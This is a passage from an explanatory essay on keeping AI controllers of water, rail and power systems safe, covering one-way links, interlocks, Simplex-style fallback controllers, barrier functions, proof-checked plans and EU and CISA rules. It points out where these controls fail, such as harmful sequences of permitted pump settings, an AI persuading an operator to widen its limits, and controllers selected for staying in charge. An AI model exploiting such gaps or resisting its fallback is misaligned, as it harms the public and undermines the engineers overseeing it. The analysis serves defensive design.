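The strictest kind of one-way link is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no data can travel back. A water company could use one to send pressure readings from a pumping station to an AI at its head office. The AI could then forecast failures, but neither the AI nor a hacker who had taken over its computer could send a command to the station through the link. The seL4 kernel also enforces one-way flows, but its guarantee, unlike the fibre's, depends on a proof about thousands of lines of code.

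*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends that plants push data out to an AI system so that the system needs no standing access to the plant's network. It also recommends one-way transfers when data must reach business networks.

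With a one-way link, the receiver cannot confirm that the data arrived. If the link fails, the AI may keep forecasting from old readings, much as FirstEnergy's operators kept trusting an outdated screen in 2003. Putting the time on every reading allows the receiving computer to notice when new ones stop coming. The link also doesn't prevent the AI from affecting equipment through people, since an operator can read the forecast and turn a valve. It is unsuitable for an AI that controls equipment directly, as Google's cooling system does, because that AI has to send commands to the equipment.

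An interlock makes a dangerous combination of actions impossible. A microwave oven, for example, cannot run with its door open. On a railway, the interlocking between signals and points stops a signaller from clearing two trains onto conflicting routes. A hard-wired interlock uses switches and relays instead of a program, so no message can alter it. If an AI planned the train movements, its errors could delay trains but could not make the signals clear conflicting routes.

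An interlock can block an action only if someone has identified it as forbidden beforehand and found a way to detect it. It can keep two trains off conflicting routes, but it probably can't stop a plan that leaves passengers stuck in a hot tunnel for three hours, because every signal along the way may be correct.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Many useful limits are too complicated for a switch to enforce. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed Simplex, a design for such cases that lets a system use a controller nobody can fully verify. According to *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's, Simplex combines a complex, high-performance subsystem with a simple fallback and logic that switches between them. The complex part runs the equipment as long as its commands pass a safety check. If they fail, the simple part takes over. Crenshaw (2008),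 in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the resulting system as having the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going matters more than having several complex controllers that vote. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's 2001 paper, explains that dividing resources among several versions can make a system either more or less reliable.

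The usual formula for reliability shows why. The probability that a component works without failure for a time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is its failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends its whole budget on one complex controller, and that λt is 0.1 over a year. The controller then has a 90 per cent chance of working all year. If the company builds three versions instead, each with a third of the budget, each might fail three times as often and have only a 74 per cent chance. The chance that at least two of the three work is

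3 × 0.74² − 2 × 0.74³ = 0.83,

even if their failures are independent. Voting has made the system worse.

Suppose the company spends half the budget on a core that is a tenth as complex. If the failure rate is proportional to complexity and inversely proportional to the money spent, λt for the core is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.02, which gives it a 98 per cent chance of working all year. The complex controller gets the other half of the budget and fails more often than before, but its failures are not dangerous as long as the check catches them. If the complex controller is an AI, engineers can verify the core and the check without understanding the AI's parameters.

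### Pump settings within a fixed range

Suppose that the pressure in a town's water main must stay between 3 and 6 bar. Every minute, an AI proposes a pump speed, and a simple verified controller either passes it on or overrules it. The simple controller cannot wait until the pressure reaches 6 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar per second, and slowing the pump takes 3 seconds, it has to take over at

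6 − 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 bar.

If the pressure can fall by 0.1 bar per second, the lower threshold is 3.3 bar. The AI can operate freely between 3.3 and 5.4 bar, but it can't use the rest of the range, which is kept as a margin for a safe handover.

This blocks any single setting that would push the pressure out of range, whether the cause is a faulty forecast, a hidden aim or a hacker. It does so even if the AI has talked an operator into approving the setting, but that protection disappears if the same operator can widen the range on the AI's advice. The company should therefore require someone else to approve changes to the limits, preferably when nobody is in a hurry.

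The range does not block every harmful sequence of permitted settings, and low-bandwidth oracles have the same weakness. Suppose the main draws on a tank that holds 600 cubic metres, of which the fire service needs 100 in reserve. If the AI keeps the pressure perfect but lets the tank lose 50 cubic metres an hour, the tank will be down to the reserve after ten hours, even though the AI never proposed a forbidden setting.

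Sudden changes between permitted settings can also do damage. When the flow in a pipe changes abruptly, a pressure wave travels along it. The size of the wave is approximately

Δp = ρ × a × Δv,

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the water's speed. For a wave travelling at 1,000 metres per second and a change of half a metre per second, this is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 pascals, or 5 bar. The pressure may be within the range before the change and again after the wave dies away, but the wave itself can burst a pipe. Repeated changes can reinforce it if they coincide with its reflections. The threshold of 5.4 bar is no protection, because it rests on the assumption that pressure never rises faster than 0.2 bar per second.

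Engineers can close both gaps by adding limits. A cap on how quickly the pump may change speed deals with the wave. For the tank, the simple controller could allow the AI to use at most half of the water above the reserve in any hour. If V is the volume in the tank, this means that

V(next hour) − 100 ≥ ½ × (V(now) − 100).

A full tank could then fall to 350 cubic metres after one hour, 225 after two and about 163 after three, but no sequence of permitted settings could take it below 100. Control engineers call V − 100 a barrier function because the rule keeps it at or above zero.

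The rule would still fail if the tank had an unknown leak. If the tank also loses 30 cubic metres an hour through a crack, an AI that uses its full allowance will start drawing on the reserve in the fourth hour. The rule also doesn't cover whether the water is clean, or the risk that every pumping station in the region stays within its own limits but they all start their pumps just when the power grid is weakest.

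### Checking a plan against a model of the world

A list of limits grows as engineers think of new harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes a more general method. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if three components together provide a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

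For the pump, the world model would cover the pipes, the tank and the town's demand for water. The specification might require less than a one-in-a-million chance of a burst pipe or an empty reserve over the next day. The AI would propose a schedule for the whole day and a proof that it meets the specification, and the verifier would reject any schedule whose proof failed. Checking the whole schedule would catch harmful sequences that a check on individual settings misses. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design also compares predicted harm with a limit, but its estimates come from a trained predictor and there is no proof to check.

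The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to make this practical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped that demonstrating it in areas such as energy would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

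That plan has changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical equipment, although existing projects continue. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Balancing an energy grid is still among the examples ARIA hopes to demonstrate, but a demonstration on a working grid looks unlikely before the programme ends in 2027.

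The tools may still be useful for infrastructure. Ammann's thesis describes certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The barrier function for the tank is a simple example. Directly proving the stability of a power grid controlled by a neural network may be too difficult, but another AI could search for a certificate and a small trusted program could check it. This is similar to running only programs that come with a proof of safety, except that the proof also covers the grid.

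The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. A proof establishes that the pipes are safe if they behave as the model describes, and if the model leaves out pressure waves, a correct proof can accompany a schedule that bursts the main. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof puts the chance of a burst at one in a million, but that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has left out something that raises it to 5 per cent. The overall chance is then about

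0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure in the proof.

More accurate predictions do not necessarily remove this risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory or its account of how things change, then lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated with new data. For example, a model of a water system that is accurate on every ordinary day could still be wrong on the day a pipe bursts.

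Dalrymple and co-authors anticipated part of the problem by asking that the model cover all the relevant effects and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. In the tank example, a cautious model might assume a leak of up to 30 cubic metres an hour. The AI could then use at most half the water above the reserve, minus 30 cubic metres. Once fewer than 60 cubic metres remained above the reserve, the pump would have to add water. This protects the reserve against any leak up to the assumed size but leaves the AI less flexibility.

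Other replies are to measure the model's error or watch for it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which systems learned world models with a measurable error. This helps most where data are plentiful, and data on disasters rarely are. Ammann's thesis proposes checking during operation whether new observations still fit the model. Such a check would probably catch a slow leak, since the tank would empty faster than predicted. It would help less with a pressure wave, which may burst the pipe before anyone can respond to the mismatch.

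### How much a controller must know about itself

If a safe controller had to contain a rich model of itself, it might try to get around the safeguards above. People sometimes cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to argue that a controller does need such a model. Their paper's title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

In their setting, a system is in some state s, a regulator takes an action r, and the outcome depends on both. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so that

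r = h(s)

for some function h. They called this correspondence a model.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title claims. A card on the wall that tells operators to run one pump when demand is low, two when it is medium and three when it is high is a function of this kind, but nobody could use it to predict tomorrow's demand. The theorem's only measure of a regulator is how predictable the result is, so one that held the pressure at a ruinous 9 bar every day would rate as well as one that held it at 4. The function h describes a response to the system under control, and the theorem does not require the regulator to represent itself.

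The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, is more informative. Roughly, to cancel a certain kind of disturbance completely, even when the equipment's characteristics vary slightly, a feedback controller must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal.

Suppose that a steady leak lowers the pressure by 1 bar, and that a controller raises it by 4 times whatever error remains. The remaining error e satisfies

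e = 1 − 4e,

so it settles at 0.2 bar. It can't reach zero, because a controller that saw no error would stop compensating for the leak. Engineers solve this by having the controller add up the error over time and act on the running total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and it then holds the correction steady. It can cancel a steady leak because it can itself produce a steady signal. To cancel a daily rise and fall in demand, the controller would need a component that oscillates once a day.

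This is a very limited model of the disturbance. A controller does need an accurate model of the effects of its actions, which is the first level of self-model. If someone rewires a pump so that a higher setting slows it down, the controller will respond to low pressure by raising the setting, which will lower the pressure further. Designers can build in knowledge of these effects, or the controller can learn them from data.

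A controller also benefits from the second level, information about its own abilities and faults. Suppose demand is so high that the pressure stays too low even with the pump at full speed. The running total keeps growing. When demand falls, the controller keeps the pump at full speed until the total has come down, so the pressure overshoots. Engineers prevent this by signalling to the controller when the pump has reached its limit. They also want the controller to detect a broken sensor and hand over to the fallback.

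It is more debatable whether the AI needs to represent its own continuation. A controller that plans a day ahead would do better if it had the information that it would be switched off at 3 a.m., since it could fill the tank first. But the plan only has to include the fact that "from 3 a.m., the fallback controls the pump". The controller can use this fact without the fourth level, identity, because the fact concerns the pump. The plant needs someone or something in control at all times, but that need not be the AI. The AI can send a signal every second to a separate timer, which switches to the fallback when the signal stops, whether or not the AI represents being switched off.

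Companies could accidentally give controllers an interest in continuing to run if they selected them for staying in charge as many hours as possible. Consequence-invariant training rules out such selection for an adviser, but a controller that learns from its results needs feedback on what its actions achieve. That feedback should measure the state of the water supply, regardless of how much of the day the fallback was running it.

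### Guidance from the cyber agencies

In their guidance, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies expect language models to be used mainly in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models detect faults and forecast maintenance closer to the machines.

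The guidance asks companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. It does not treat that person as a sufficient barrier. It warns that when an AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, and that people who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. It therefore also recommends:

- thresholds for safe behaviour, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control;
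- training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses;
- finding out how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults.

The last recommendation matters because an operator who doesn't know how often a pump alarm is wrong will either shut down healthy pumps or learn to ignore the alarm.

For systems that only make recommendations, the agencies suggest feeding the advice into the procedure a company already uses to approve changes, which relies more heavily on the approver. One of their examples shows how easily planners can overlook a risk of pure advice. An imaginary company wants an AI to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The assessment does not mention the risk that a generator fails because the AI gave no warning.

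All of this is voluntary. The agencies also point out that current international AI standards mostly cover ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but most of those for infrastructure have not yet taken effect. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if companies intend it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

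Railways are not on that list but come under separate rules for AI in regulated products, which apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that the first test is again whether the AI is a safety component or is itself a regulated product. For rail, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to the EU's railway legislation.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. Awareness is a modest requirement, since an operator who knows about automation bias may still have only 60 seconds to veto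 a setting. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, goes further and calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which are similar to an interlock or Sha's simple controller.

Article 14 therefore does not treat a person's approval as enough. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the classification excludes many advisory systems because a person must act before their advice affects the equipment. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on its draft guidelines.

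| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly change anything |
| Water | A pressure sensor for drinking water; predictions of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline with independent safety systems |
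| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; forecasts of grid imbalances |

The outage warnings go to a control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent the outage. The Commission reasons that the system does not act by itself, is one safeguard among several, and does not cause an outage when it gives a false warning. In California in 2022, however, a dispatcher who misread an emergency notice cut off about 35,000 customers. The Commission's reasoning also omits missed warnings, and other sources of information do not always make up for them, as FirstEnergy's case showed.

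The European Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances could mislead companies that trade electricity, and that this could affect the stability of the grid and the supply of power. It still doesn't classify the system as high-risk, because the link to the harm is not direct. But this is how a performative prediction acts on the world, and a person supervising the forecaster does not control how the traders respond.

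A narrow high-risk category is defensible, because almost any forecast can affect a grid somehow, and heavy duties on all of them might discourage tools that make the grid safer. But the boundary is hard to apply, and a company could have trouble telling whether a tool it bought is high-risk. Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but the Commission also lists anomaly detection in grid data that operators check as not high-risk, because it only enriches their decision-making.

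An amendment in July 2026 made the provider's description of a system more important. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or better performance do not qualify. But the amended definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. A company selling the pump AI to save electricity could argue that it has no safety function, but the AI might well be covered anyway because it can burst a water main.

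Other conditions narrow the high-risk category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that an AI system qualifies only if the authorities have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same pump software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

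Aviation regulators take a different approach to collision warnings and require pilots to follow resolution advisories. Safety then depends mainly on how well engineers designed and tested the warning system. A grid operator with only a minute to veto an AI's setting relies on the AI's design and testing in much the same way. But if the AI counts only as a decision aid, the high-risk rules do not require testing to a comparable standard.
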